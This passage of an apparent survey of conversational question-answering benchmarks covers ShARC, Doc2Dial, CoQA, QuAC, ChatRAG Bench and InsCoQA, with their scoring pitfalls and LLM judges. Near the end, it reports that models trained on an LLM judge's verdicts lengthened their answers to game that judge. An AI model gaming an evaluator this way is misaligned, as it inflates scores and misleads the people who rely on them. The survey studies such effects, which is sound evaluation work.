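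A program divided each page into spans and marked which ones stated a condition and which gave a solution. It then outlined each conversation message by message, choosing who speaks, which span the message is about, and whether the speaker is asking or answering. About 70 crowdworkers wrote the messages from these outlines, with one person writing both sides of a conversation and earning $1.50 to $2 per conversation.

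This method labels every message with its source text at no extra cost, but the conversations follow the program's outlines of what a person might ask. Workers could reject a message that made no sense, and they rejected about 4% of the messages in a sample of 700 outlines. The most common complaint was that the chosen text was not really a condition. Feng and colleagues noticed that some workers adjusted their wording to fit a poor outline instead of rejecting it, because the pay was the same.

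About a quarter of the agent's messages are questions to the user. In one conversation about veterans' benefits, for example, the agent checks the user's circumstances over several exchanges before giving a solution.

Systems had to identify the span that a user's message referred to and the span on which the agent's next message should be based. A BERT model scored a word-overlap F1 of 66.6 on the first task and 53.2 on the second. The second is harder because the system has to decide what to do next as well as understand the user. Part of the difficulty is that the program planning the conversations picked the next condition at random from those still open, so no system could reliably predict it and get a perfect score.

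Giving the model the whole history instead of the last two messages raised these scores by only about one point. In a separate test of wording, a model received the correct span, wrote the agent's message and scored 30.6 BLEU. The researchers did not report human scores for any of these tasks.

### MultiDoc2Dial: the conversation moves to another page

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MultiDoc2Dial*, cut up the Doc2Dial conversations and joined pieces about different pages. They cut only where the agent had answered a question and the user was not about to follow it up. The pages for the joined pieces were linked, shared a parent topic, or were picked at random from the same website. Workers rewrote more than 6,000 messages that no longer made sense in their new place. The researchers thought the original wording was a little more natural than the rewrites.

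The dataset has 4,796 conversations, and 80% of them use more than one page, though each reply is based on a span from a single page. The system has to search all 488 pages, using retrieval methods like those developed for OR-QuAC, and then either find the right span or write the agent's reply. The first systems had an F1 of 43.7 for the span and 36.0 for the reply.

Some questions have several reasonable answers. Two experts judged 15% of a sample of 100 user questions to be ambiguous, and 20% after seeing the passages that a system had retrieved. The agent in the recorded conversations never asks what the user meant in these cases, as a good adviser would, and the researchers left clarifying questions for later work.

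*DialDoc 2022 Shared Task* (Feng, Patel and Wan, 2022) describes a contest on MultiDoc2Dial in which eight teams competed in the final phase. The winning system, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and an affiliated research centre, scored an F1 of 52.1 for its replies, compared with 35.9 for the organisers' baseline. The same team also won on pages about Covid-19, a subject absent from the training data, but scored only 34.7. Trained systems had evidently learned a good deal about the four original websites that did not carry over to a new one, though the Covid test had only 126 items. People only ranked the replies of the top three teams, so there is no score for human performance here either.

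### Customer service, troubleshooting and household tasks

In the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (ABCD, 2021), people play both a customer and an agent, and the agent follows a manual called the Agent Guidelines, which restricts what the agent may do. The system only talks in ShARC and Doc2Dial, but in ABCD it must also choose the agent's next action and fill in its details. Actions include recovering a username, resetting two-factor authentication and checking when a payment is due.

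ABCD contains over 10,000 conversations covering 55 kinds of customer request, all in online retail. According to *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations* (2024), the tasks include managing accounts, tracking deliveries and handling refunds. The best of the first models was 50.8 percentage points less accurate than people, a much larger gap than the 21 F1 points between BiDAF++ and people on CoQA and QuAC.

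Order matters in ABCD because the manual prescribes a sequence of actions for each request. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how to detect failing conversations early, counts an ABCD conversation as successful if the agent completes at least 80% of the required actions in order, so an agent may miss one action in a request that needs five. This allowance makes sense for conversations that ended early, but it would also pass an agent who skipped an identity check and did everything else.

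FloDial (2021), from IBM Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, contains 2,738 conversations that crowdworkers wrote from 12 troubleshooting flowcharts for problems such as a car that won't start. Each box in a chart contains a check, and the user's reply determines which box comes next. The user may also ask how to do a check, in which case the system has to find the explanation in a manual and then return to the same box. The system writes the agent's next message, and BLEU measures how closely it matches the recorded one. The messages aren't labelled with their boxes, so the system has to learn to work out its position in the chart from the messages alone. The researchers' model could, to some extent, follow charts that were not in its training data.

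Wizard of Tasks (2022), from Amazon, covers cooking and home improvement. Crowdworkers played a person doing a task and an assistant with instructions from Whole Foods Market recipes and wikiHow articles. They produced 549 conversations with 18,077 messages, or about 33 per conversation. Models identified the purpose of a user's message well, with an F1 above 85, but were poor at writing answers to users' questions, scoring about 27 on BERTScore, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling.

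When someone following a recipe says "Done, what's next?", the system can't answer from the recipe alone. It also has to keep track of which step the person has just finished. People also ask about things the instructions leave out, such as what to use in place of a missing ingredient. *Task2Dial* (2022), a related dataset of conversations between someone giving instructions and someone following them, deliberately includes clarification questions whose answers may not be in the document.

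### Demands that CoQA and QuAC do not make

The table compares the benchmarks on four abilities. CoQA and QuAC require none of them, but they do require a system to follow the subject of a conversation.

| Benchmark | Does the answer depend on the user's situation? | Is there a required order? | What must the system keep track of? | Does the system ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShARC | Yes | No | Conditions already settled | Yes |
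| Doc2Dial and MultiDoc2Dial | Yes | Rarely | Conditions already settled | Yes |
| ABCD | Yes | Yes | Actions already taken | Yes |
| FloDial | Yes | Yes | Current box in the flowchart | Yes |
| Wizard of Tasks | Sometimes | Yes | Current step | Sometimes |

Questions from the system are the hardest of these to score. A recorded conversation contains only the reply to the question that a person asked, so it may not answer the system's question. On the maternity rule, a system could ask about either notice or employment first, since the order does not affect the result. But ShARC has only one reference question at each point, and BLEU penalises a system that asks about the other condition. When Verma and colleagues accepted a question about any condition that was still open, where they could identify the conditions automatically, the models' BLEU scores rose by an average of 16%.

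A more direct measure is whether the user ends up with the right decision. Saeidi and colleagues tested this with people on 100 ShARC questions. Some participants read the rule and decided for themselves, while others only answered follow-up questions without seeing the rule. The second group was right 93% of the time, compared with 68% for the first, and took about half as long. The follow-up questions came from ShARC's human-written conversations rather than a trained system, so the result shows how useful an accurate system would be but doesn't measure how close the systems of 2018 came to that accuracy.

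## Why large language models find the older tests easy, and where they still score low

Wu and colleagues called the older benchmarks easy for large language models but gave no model's score on CoQA or QuAC as evidence. In tests other researchers have run since 2020, models prompted without training on the benchmark do fairly well on CoQA and badly on QuAC. Much of the difference comes from the length of the expected answers.

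### The scores

According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 85.0 on CoQA's development questions and 44.3 on QuAC's when given a few worked examples and no further training. With instructions alone, it scored 81.5 and 41.5. People score 89.8 and 80.8 on the same questions, so GPT-3 with examples was 4.8 points behind them on CoQA and 36.5 points behind on QuAC. BiDAF++, a much smaller model that researchers trained on QuAC in 2018, had scored 60.6 on the same QuAC questions.

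In *ChatQA*, Liu, Ping and colleagues at Nvidia tested twelve newer models zero-shot on ten conversational datasets, which they call ChatRAG Bench. They built four of the twelve by training Meta's Llama models on conversations about documents, though not on CoQA or QuAC. The table shows word-overlap F1 for eight of the twelve, as well as for GPT-3 and people.

| System | CoQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|
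| GPT-3, few-shot | 85.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 81.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama2-Chat-70B | 80.4 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.3 | 37.2 |
| ChatQA-1.0-70B | 78.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.4 | 40.3 |
| Llama3-Instruct-70B | 77.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 72.3 | 25.8 |
| Command R+ | 69.7 | 34.2 |
| People | 89.8 | 80.8 |

GPT-4 scored lower on CoQA than GPT-3 had, even when GPT-3 was given no worked examples. GPT-4 is very unlikely to be worse at reading. GPT-3 was built to continue whatever text it received, while GPT-4 is a chat model, and chat models tend to reply in full sentences. Liu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models wrote long answers, so they adjusted the instructions for each dataset to get shorter ones, asking for just a few words on CoQA. Any extra words that remain lower the score.

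The QuAC scores are not strictly comparable either. Liu and colleagues replaced QuAC's single section with much longer documents averaging 15,000 words, and gave each model the five passages that a search program ranked highest. But searching doesn't explain the low scores, because GPT-3 scored only 44.3 when no search was needed. In 2026, Alushi and colleagues found that a small Llama 3 model scored only 38.0 on QuAC when given the correct passage.

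The newest models in the table date from spring 2024, and today's leading models are far stronger. Their answers are probably better but won't necessarily share more words with the reference answers.

### Three meanings of "easy"

A benchmark might be called easy because models score above people, because people accept the models' answers as right, or because it no longer separates good models from better ones. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

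Fine-tuned systems passed the human score on CoQA but not on QuAC. None of the twelve prompted models that Liu and colleagues tested came within nine points of the human score on CoQA, and they were much further behind on QuAC. If an easy benchmark is one where models outscore people, neither was easy for these twelve.

Liu and colleagues asked people to compare answers from GPT-4 and ChatQA-1.0-70B on 60 questions from each of ten datasets, with three judges per question. On CoQA, 80.0% of the judgements were ties, the highest share for any dataset. Judges preferred GPT-4's answer in 12.2% and ChatQA's in 7.8%. A tie could mean that both answers were right or that both were wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy. But both models had an average F1 of nearly 80, so in most ties both answers were probably right.

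CoQA is a poor guide to which prompted model is better, although none of the models tested is close to the human score on it. Llama2-Chat-70B came first on CoQA but eleventh of twelve on average across the ten datasets. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 2.7 points on CoQA, but on ConvFinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, it scored 46.9 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2.

Low scores on a benchmark do not mean it separates models better. INSCIT, which requires searching Wikipedia and sometimes combining passages, looks much harder than CoQA but gives even less information about which model to choose. The twelve models all scored between 30.1 and 36.3 on INSCIT, a narrower range than CoQA's 69.7 to 80.4.

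### Features that CoQA shares with QuAC

CoQA might be easy because the passage is short and supplied, the answers mostly use the passage's own words, a question rarely depends on more than the last turn or two, and the texts are public, so a model may have seen them in training. QuAC shares all these features, so researchers can use it to test whether they are enough to produce high scores.

CoQA's passages average 271 words, and the system has the advantage of not having to search for them, as some benchmarks require. QuAC's sections are also short, averaging 440 tokens in the development set. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, so it had room for an entire section and the conversation so far.

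**Copyable answers.** The limit for a system that copies its answers is 97.8 on CoQA, according to Yatskar, and 100 on QuAC.

His sample explains why the limit for copied answers on CoQA is so high. Only about 9% of its answers involved any change other than a plain "yes" or "no", and nearly half of these changes were small grammar fixes, such as turning "foot" into "by foot". The others added a pronoun, counted things, or chose between options in the question. Together, these answers lower the limit by 2.2 points, so a copied span loses only about 24 points on each of them on average. QuAC's answers are even easier to copy, since all of them are spans, but prompted models score about half as high on it as on CoQA.

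CoQA requires little conversation history. People do badly on its shortest questions without any history, but the last two turns are nearly enough, and history matters much less across the whole dataset. Augmented DrQA, one of the first systems in the CoQA paper, scored 62.7 with no history, 66.8 with one turn, 67.2 with two, and 64.5 with all of them. A system can do fairly well with no history because nearly a third of the questions stand alone, and it can sometimes guess from the passage who "he" is.

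BiDAF++ has been tested on the development questions of both benchmarks. On CoQA, Yatskar found that it scored 63.4 with no history and 69.2 with three turns, a gain of 5.8 points. On QuAC, Choi and colleagues found that it scored 51.8 with no history and 60.6 with two turns, a gain of 8.8 points, and that a third turn added nothing. QuAC therefore depends somewhat more on history, but the useful part is again the last two turns, which a large language model can easily take into account. The three-point difference between the gains is also far too small to explain why GPT-3 scored 40 points lower on QuAC.

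CoQA's passages come from sources such as Project Gutenberg, CNN and Wikipedia, and large language models learn from huge collections of public text. A model that had memorised a benchmark's answers could score well without reading the passage.

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers searched its training text for 13-word sequences that also appeared in the benchmarks, and removed each match along with about 200 characters on either side. A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So after training, they compared GPT-3's scores on "dirty" benchmark questions, whose text shared any 13-word sequence with the training collection, and "clean" ones, whose text shared none.

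On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 85.3 on the 5,107 dirty questions and 87.1 on the 2,876 clean ones. (The overall score in this check was 86.0 rather than 85.0 because the researchers drew a different random set of worked examples.) If GPT-3 had been relying on memory, it should have scored lower on the clean questions. On QuAC, only 38 of 7,353 questions were clean, too few for a useful comparison, so the researchers inspected some of the matches by hand. In every match they inspected, the training text contained the Wikipedia passage but not the questions or answers. Having seen the passage before gives little advantage, because the test supplies it.

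This is good evidence that memorisation did not produce GPT-3's scores, though not proof. The clean questions could be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. The researchers thought this was unlikely, partly because much smaller models, which can memorise less, showed similar differences between clean and dirty questions.

The check also applies only to GPT-3. The later models may have been trained on CoQA's development questions and answers, which have been public since 2018 and which Liu and colleagues used for their tests. But these models scored lower than GPT-3, so they probably had not memorised many of the answers.

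### Short answers and long ones

The most important difference between the two benchmarks is answer length, which averages 2.7 words in CoQA and 14.6 tokens in QuAC. ChatRAG Bench can show whether answer length matters across more datasets. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 what kind of answer to give on each dataset, and the table sorts the datasets by GPT-4's score.

| Dataset | Subject | Answer requested | Search needed? | GPT-4 |
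|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA | Financial reports | A number or a calculation | No | 81.3 |
| SQA | Wikipedia tables | One or more names or other items | No | 79.2 |
| CoQA | Stories, news and other texts | A few words | No | 77.4 |
| QReCC | Web pages | One sentence | Yes | 52.0 |
| HybriDial | Wikipedia text and tables | One sentence | No | 49.8 |
| TopiOCQA | Wikipedia | A few words or one sentence | Yes | 45.1 |
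| DoQA | Cooking, travel and films | One sentence | No | 43.4 |
| QuAC | Wikipedia, mostly biographies | One sentence | Yes | 40.3 |
| INSCIT | Wikipedia | One sentence | Yes | 36.3 |
| Doc2Dial | Public-service websites | One sentence | Yes | 34.2 |

The ConvFinQA score is the percentage of exactly correct numbers, and the others are word-overlap F1.

GPT-4 scored above 77 on all three datasets with short answers and no higher than 52 on the rest. This gap also appears among the five datasets that supply the text, so the need to search cannot explain it. GPT-4 scored 77 to 81 on the three of these with short answers and 43 to 50 on the two with sentence-length answers. The amount of thought a question requires doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4 did better on ConvFinQA, which involves several steps of arithmetic, than on DoQA's questions about cooking and films.

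There are only a few ways to write a short answer like "Virginia" or "80", but two people who agree completely can word a sentence differently and choose different facts to put in it. This affects human scores too, with F1 of 88.8 on CoQA, 81.1 on QuAC and 43.5 on INSCIT. On QuAC, though, people must copy a span from the section, which keeps their wording similar. A language model that writes its own sentence loses that advantage.

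### When a correct answer scores zero

QuAC's dialogue about Daffy Duck contains the question "Was he the star?" The teacher marked "no" and selected the span "barely more than an unnamed bit player in this short". The table shows how five possible answers score against this span and against "No", the one-word answer a CoQA annotator might have given.

| Answer | Is it right? | F1 against QuAC's span | F1 against "No" |
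|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| No, he had a minor role | Yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| He was only an unnamed bit player | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Barely more than an unnamed bit player in this short | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| In this short he was more than a bit player | No | 0.78 | 0 |

The second answer is good but scores 0 because it shares no words with the span. The last is wrong but scores higher than three of the correct answers because it reuses seven of the span's nine counted words. Yes/no questions make up 22.1% of QuAC's development questions, so a model that replies naturally will lose points on many of them.

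QuAC's extra reference answers are also spans from the same section, so they help a model that copies a different part of the text much more than one that paraphrases.

Extra length lowers a model's score less than paraphrasing does. Choi and colleagues calculated the score of a program that always copied the whole sentence containing the answer, or declined when there was no answer. It scored 72.7 on the test set, only 8.4 points below people. Prompted models score 30 points below that program, so they must often be rewording the right sentence or choosing a different one.

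OpenAI's researchers also suggested that GPT-3 scored low on QuAC because it reads text only from left to right, which might be a handicap on tasks that involve re-reading a long passage before giving a short answer. This may have contributed, but Llama3-Instruct-70B also reads from left to right and scored 76.6 on ConvFinQA, so reading in one direction is not a general obstacle to finding facts in a document.

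### Declining to answer

A fifth of QuAC's questions have no answer in the text, and these have a large effect on the scores in ChatRAG Bench. Liu and colleagues treated any reply containing a phrase such as "cannot find" or "does not mention" as declining to answer, and replaced the reply with a standard sentence. The same sentence is the reference answer for the unanswerable questions, so a model that correctly declines gets full marks.

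This makes it possible to estimate how the models do on the answerable questions. GPT-4 correctly declined 83.5% of the unanswerable questions, which make up 20.2% of the total, so these contribute about 16.9 points to its score of 40.3. The remaining 23.4 points come from the other 79.8% of questions, so it averages about 29 on them. The table repeats the calculation for four other models.

| Model | Correctly declined | QuAC F1 | Points from declining | Estimated F1 on answerable questions |
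|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 41.8% | 34.2 | 8.4 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.9% | 37.2 | 12.5 | 31 |
| ChatQA-1.0-70B | 77.7% | 41.8 | 15.7 | 33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.4% | 40.1 | 16.3 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 83.5% | 40.3 | 16.9 | 29 |

The estimates are rough because they ignore the few points a model may get for answering a question it should have declined. Even so, all five models do about equally well on answerable questions, with GPT-4 slightly behind the others. GPT-4's lead of 3.1 points over GPT-3.5 Turbo comes entirely from declining more often when it should.

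Search failures explain only part of the low scores on answerable questions. The correct text was among the five retrieved passages about 82% of the time. Even if GPT-4 scored zero whenever the search failed, its average when the search succeeded would be only about 36. Refusals explain few of the other lost points, because GPT-4 attempted 91.4% of the answerable questions for which it had the right text.

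Liu and colleagues' training experiments also show how much declining to answer matters. They trained one version of ChatQA-1.0-70B on conversations written by people and another on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both sets included about 1,500 examples of unanswerable questions, but the human examples were better. The version trained on human conversations correctly declined 77.7% of QuAC's unanswerable questions, compared with 55.4% for the other, and scored 41.8 on QuAC, compared with 38.3. On CoQA, which has almost no unanswerable questions, the version trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations scored slightly higher.

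### GPT-4 against QuAC's human teachers

Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas (2023), in *Let the LLMs Talk*, tested more directly whether GPT-4's QuAC answers are wrong or merely different. GPT-4 played the teacher in 50 dialogues from QuAC's training set, with 359 questions in all. It saw the whole section and had to copy its answers from it word for word. A program checked that each answer appeared in the section and, if not, prompted GPT-4 again. After four failed attempts, the program recorded that GPT-4 had found no answer. The researchers had also tried GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA, but neither could reliably copy an exact span without further training.

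| How GPT-4's answer compared with the human teacher's | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, including 41 where both declined | 77 | 21.4% |
| One answer contained the other | 106 | 29.5% |
| Both answered, with different text | 104 | 29.0% |
| Only GPT-4 declined | 54 | 15.0% |
| Only the human declined | 18 | 5.0% |

In the last three rows, which make up 49.0% of the total, the two answers did not overlap, so GPT-4 would get little or no credit if the human answer were the only reference.

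Overlapping answers would get partial credit. In a related experiment where GPT-4 played both student and teacher, its answers averaged 28.2 words, compared with 15.3 for the human teachers. A 28-word answer that contains all of a 15-word reference has an F1 of about 70 out of 100. If overlapping answers all scored 70 and the rest scored 0, GPT-4 would average about 42. That is close to the 40.3 it scored in ChatRAG Bench, although the agreement may be partly luck because the two experiments gave GPT-4 different texts.

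The researchers then had people compare the answers side by side without knowing which came from GPT-4. At least three people judged each conversation, and they skipped questions with identical answers. An answer won if most of the judges chose it.

| | Human teacher better | GPT-4 better | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 11.3% | 38.6% | 50.0% |
| Naturalness | 7.1% | 42.1% | 50.7% |
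| Completeness | 5.3% | 53.8% | 40.8% |
| Overall preference, by conversation | 6.1% | 87.7% | 6.2% |

A system that would probably get an F1 of about 42 out of 100 gave a less correct answer than the human teacher on only about one in nine of the questions where their answers differed. On these questions, a low F1 comes mostly from the system and the teacher quoting different parts of the section.

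The comparison favoured GPT-4 in some ways. QuAC's teachers could choose only one span of at most 30 tokens, while GPT-4 could use up to 40 tokens and combine several spans. It combined spans on 41 questions. These looser limits probably explain much of why its answers were more complete. Some of the teachers' spans also begin or end in the middle of a sentence, which makes them less natural. Correctness should depend less on these rules, but longer answers may still have looked more correct. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.44 out of 1.

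GPT-4 also declined 54 questions that the human teachers had answered. It may have found the answers to some of these but failed to copy them exactly, while others are probably real mistakes. Its F1 score greatly understated how good its answers were, but the results do not show that GPT-4 had solved QuAC.

Li and colleagues had found a similar gap between the score and people's judgments of a BERT system's answers about QuAC passages. The gap is even wider with GPT-4.

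### What researchers use CoQA for now

Researchers still use CoQA, though often for purposes other than ranking reading systems. *DocTalk* (2025), which turns documents into artificial conversations for training language models, used it to test how well a model keeps track of a conversation. The paper notes that MTBench, a popular chat benchmark, stops at two turns, and that only 20% of the dialogues in WildBench have more than two. CoQA's conversations average 15 turns, so *DocTalk* used them to measure word-overlap F1 at each turn.

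CoQA's conversations are long, but they test memory only weakly because their questions rarely depend on more than the last two turns. A model could forget the first twelve turns and still score well on the fifteenth question. A steady score in later turns would therefore not show that the model remembers the whole conversation, though a falling score might show that a long history confuses it.

Other researchers have changed the reference answers. *Towards Adaptive Context Management for Intelligent Conversational Question Answering* (2025) used coqa_chat, a version of CoQA with more than 117,000 question-answer pairs, to test ways of fitting long conversations into a model's limited input. The answers in coqa_chat are more conversational than the originals and include relevant details from the context. This suits chat models, which tend to answer that way, but the scores are not comparable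 with those on the original CoQA. Full-sentence reference answers can also be worded in more ways, which is the same problem that lowers scores on QuAC.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses CoQA to study hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. The researchers trained a program to recognise hallucinations from the numbers a model computes while answering, then tested it on models not used in its training. The other six datasets in the study include tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

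The study keeps only the first question of each CoQA story. A first question has no history, so CoQA becomes an ordinary reading test. This is a reasonable choice for studying hallucination, but the results don't show how well a model handles conversation. When a recent paper lists CoQA among its benchmarks, it is worth checking how many turns it used.

The first questions are also not trivial for every model. Deng and colleagues measured detection with a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Calculating it requires both right and wrong answers, so their models, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, must have got some questions wrong, at least according to the study's labels. An existing method called semantic entropy, which asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign, scored 0.69 on that model's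 CoQA answers. An average F1 based on one answer per question cannot reveal such disagreement.

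## 2024: InsCoQA asks for steps drawn from several documents

Wu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China and the social media company Xiaohongshu released InsCoQA in 2024. Systems answer how-to questions with lists of steps, using several posts by ordinary users. InsCoQA relies mainly on an LLM judge to score the answers, because they run to several sentences and word-overlap F1 works badly for answers of a full sentence or more.

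### Building the dataset

People use Xiaohongshu to share advice about everyday tasks. The researchers turned this advice into conversations in six stages:

1. They collect the platform's most frequent search queries. GPT-4 removes any that are incomplete, ambiguous, out of date quickly or not about how to do something.
2. The platform's own search engine finds several posts for each query.
3. GPT-4 invents a conversation that leads from the query to a final question.
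4. GPT-4 answers the final question from the posts and condenses the answer into a numbered list of steps.
5. Three annotators discard conversations with faults such as invented facts, marketing, unsafe content, or questions and answers in each other's places.
6. GPT-4 translates everything into English.

GPT-4 therefore wrote the questions and apparently the reference answers too, since the researchers name no other model for that stage. They say the invented conversation draws on the posts, but the prompt they published for it includes only the query. A final question could therefore ask for something the posts don't cover, as QuAC's students often did, and InsCoQA has no category for unanswerable questions.

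The researchers then inspected 10% of the dataset and found 95.15% of that sample accurate. If the same rate holds in the test set, about 135 of its 2,793 conversations are faulty. The faults the annotators listed do not include missing steps or steps in the wrong order.

The full dataset has 13,959 conversations in 13 subject areas, including cooking, technology, makeup, travel and relationships. The table compares it with CoQA.

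| | InsCoQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per conversation | 4.1 posts | 1 passage |
| Total length of the texts | 606 words | 271 words |
| Turns per conversation | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| Questions scored per conversation | 1 (the last) | All |
| Typical reference answer | 6.5 steps, about 83 words | 2.7 words |
| Author of the questions | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |

The 606 words are the total for a conversation, so each post is only about 140 words long. Some conversations have just one post.

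### What InsEval measures

A model receives the posts, the conversation so far and the final question. It writes an ordinary answer, then summarises it as a numbered list of steps. The scoring method, InsEval, produces four numbers. An LLM judge, by default Alibaba's small Qwen2-7B-Instruct, provides the first two:

- **Judge score.** The judge rates the ordinary answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference answer.
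- **Task completion rate.** The judge counts the model's steps that also appear in the reference list, and divides by the number of reference steps.
- **ROUGE-L**, calculated once over words and once over characters, compares the ordinary answer with the reference answer.

Wu and colleagues tested four models, with these results on the test set:

| Model | Judge score | Task completion | ROUGE-L (words) | ROUGE-L (characters) |
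|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.55 | 91.37% | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 7.85 | 87.83% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 7.46 | 83.38% | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.49 | 82.98% | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The reference lists in the test set average 6.6 steps, so GPT-4 left out a little over half a step per answer and Llama 3.1 just over one. These averages may understate the problem for someone who needs every step. If the omissions fell at random, an answer with 6.6 steps would be complete about 55% of the time for GPT-4 and 29% for Llama 3.1. The real figures depend on whether omissions cluster in certain conversations, which can't be determined from the averages.

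WizardLM-2 has the lowest ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap, of the four models but the second-highest judge score and completion rate. The judge could be giving high scores to good answers that are worded differently from the reference answers, or it could be rewarding something other than quality, such as length.

### Is it harder than CoQA?

Wu and colleagues call InsCoQA more challenging than earlier benchmarks, but they did not run any model on both InsCoQA and an earlier benchmark. GPT-4's 91% completion on InsCoQA can't be compared with its F1 of 77.4 on CoQA, because completion is the share of reference steps that a judge found in its answers, while F1 measures the words its answers share with the reference answers.

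InsCoQA is more demanding than CoQA in some ways. A CoQA answer is usually a few words from one place in a passage, while an InsCoQA answer has to select and organise advice by several people, and leave out more material.

Other features make it easier than the description suggests. The prompt already contains the posts that the search engine retrieved, although Wu and colleagues write that the benchmark assesses a model's ability to retrieve guidance. Because all the posts came from a search for the query, the model doesn't have to pick them out from a mass of irrelevant text. And 606 words is little to read, even for a model from 2020.

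The questions are also common ones about everyday life, so a model may know how to do the task without reading anything. The researchers did not report a score without the posts, or with only one of them, so the published scores don't show how much the answers depend on the documents, or on having more than one.

GPT-4's score may also be inflated because GPT-4 wrote the references. There are usually several good ways to explain a task, and GPT-4's answers are likely to include the same points, at the same level of detail, as its references. Another model whose answers differed would lose credit for omitting steps that a person might not miss. GPT-4 may well be the best of the four models, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

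### How far to trust the judge

An LLM judge can make systematic errors. It may favour longer answers or answers from its own family of models (self-preference), or it may score too generously. To check their choice of judge, Wu and colleagues scored the answers to the validation questions a second time with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Completion, Qwen2-7B as judge | Completion, GPT-4 as judge | Change in points |
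|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.77% | 79.64% | −11.1 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 85.64% | 72.38% | −13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 79.38% | 69.92% | −9.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 78.83% | 68.83% | −10.0 |

The ranking stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that a small judge is good enough, which is probably true for telling GPT-4 from the others. But Llama 3.1 and Mistral are about half a point apart on the validation questions and swap places on the test questions, so their order means little.

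The absolute scores are less reliable. Changing the judge shifted every model's score by more than the 5.1-point gap between the top two, and the researchers did not compare either judge with human judges. GPT-4's completion rate could be 91%, 80% or lower.

There is no sign that GPT-4 favoured itself as a judge. If it had, its own score should have fallen less than the other three models' scores, but it fell slightly more than their average. This check cannot detect the advantage GPT-4 gets from the references, because both judges used the same ones.

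In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested judges of step-by-step instructions more thoroughly. They extracted 351,162 procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 as a test. A model is given a goal, a list of materials and a number of steps, and writes the procedure. The judge looks for a critical failure, meaning an omission, contradiction or other fault that stops the reader from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable. The score is the percentage of procedures without a critical failure.

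In pilot studies, annotators found this difficult to judge. Some marked every difference from the reference as critical, and others overlooked obvious failures in smoothly written text. Their agreement was 0.273 out of 1. After better training and a qualification test, three annotators reached an agreement of 0.593 on 200 examples.

Five leading language models agreed with the majority of these annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of the examples, and GPT-5 agreed most often. Individual annotators agreed with the others on 84.7% to 88.5%, so GPT-5 was almost as reliable as a person. A small model trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts agreed with the human majority on 80.5%.

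They also looked for self-preference by having four judges, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their own project, score the same answers by GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The judges gave different scores but the same ranking. Together with the InsCoQA comparison, this suggests that changing the judge changes the percentages but usually not the ranking of clearly different models.

A more serious worry is that longer answers may inflate the scores. Chang and colleagues used the small judge's verdicts as a reward for training other models. When they left out a separate reward for staying close to the reference's length, answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times that length and the scores rose sharply. They attributed these gains to gaming the judge, not to better instructions.

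InsEval has no such control. A longer list gives a model more chances to include a reference step, and the completion rate does not penalise steps that match no reference step. Long answers might explain WizardLM-2's odd combination of scores, since they would also lower its ROUGE-L, but Wu and colleagues did not report how long each model's answers were.

### The right steps in the wrong order

InsEval's formula for completion ignores order, even though the instructions to the models require a "logical and causal order". One short procedure shows why this matters. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, use an article from the how-to website wikiHow on making cake flour from ordinary flour:

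1. Fill a cup with ordinary flour and level it off.
2. Take out two tablespoons.
3. Add the same amount of cornstarch.
4. Sift the mixture five times.

Suppose a model gives all four steps, but in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. A cook following them would remove two tablespoons of flour, then measure a full cup, sift it, and leave the cornstarch unmixed on top. The completion rate is still 4 ÷ 4, or 100%, because the answer includes every reference step.

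*Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (Anika and Miah, 2025) describes measures that do take order into account. One uses the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but compares whole steps instead of words. It divides the length of that subsequence by the number of reference steps. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model gives 2, 1, 4, 3, the longest subsequence in the correct order has two steps, such as 1 and 3, so the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

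Another measure, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of steps:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Four steps make six pairs. Two of them (1–2 and 3–4) are reversed and the other four are in the correct order, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33. A list in perfect order scores 1 and a completely reversed one scores −1.

The table shows how four answers score on these measures. The third includes all the right steps but also an instruction to stir in two tablespoons of baking powder, which does not belong in cake flour.

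| Answer | Completion | Longest common subsequence | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 100% | 2 of 4 | No |
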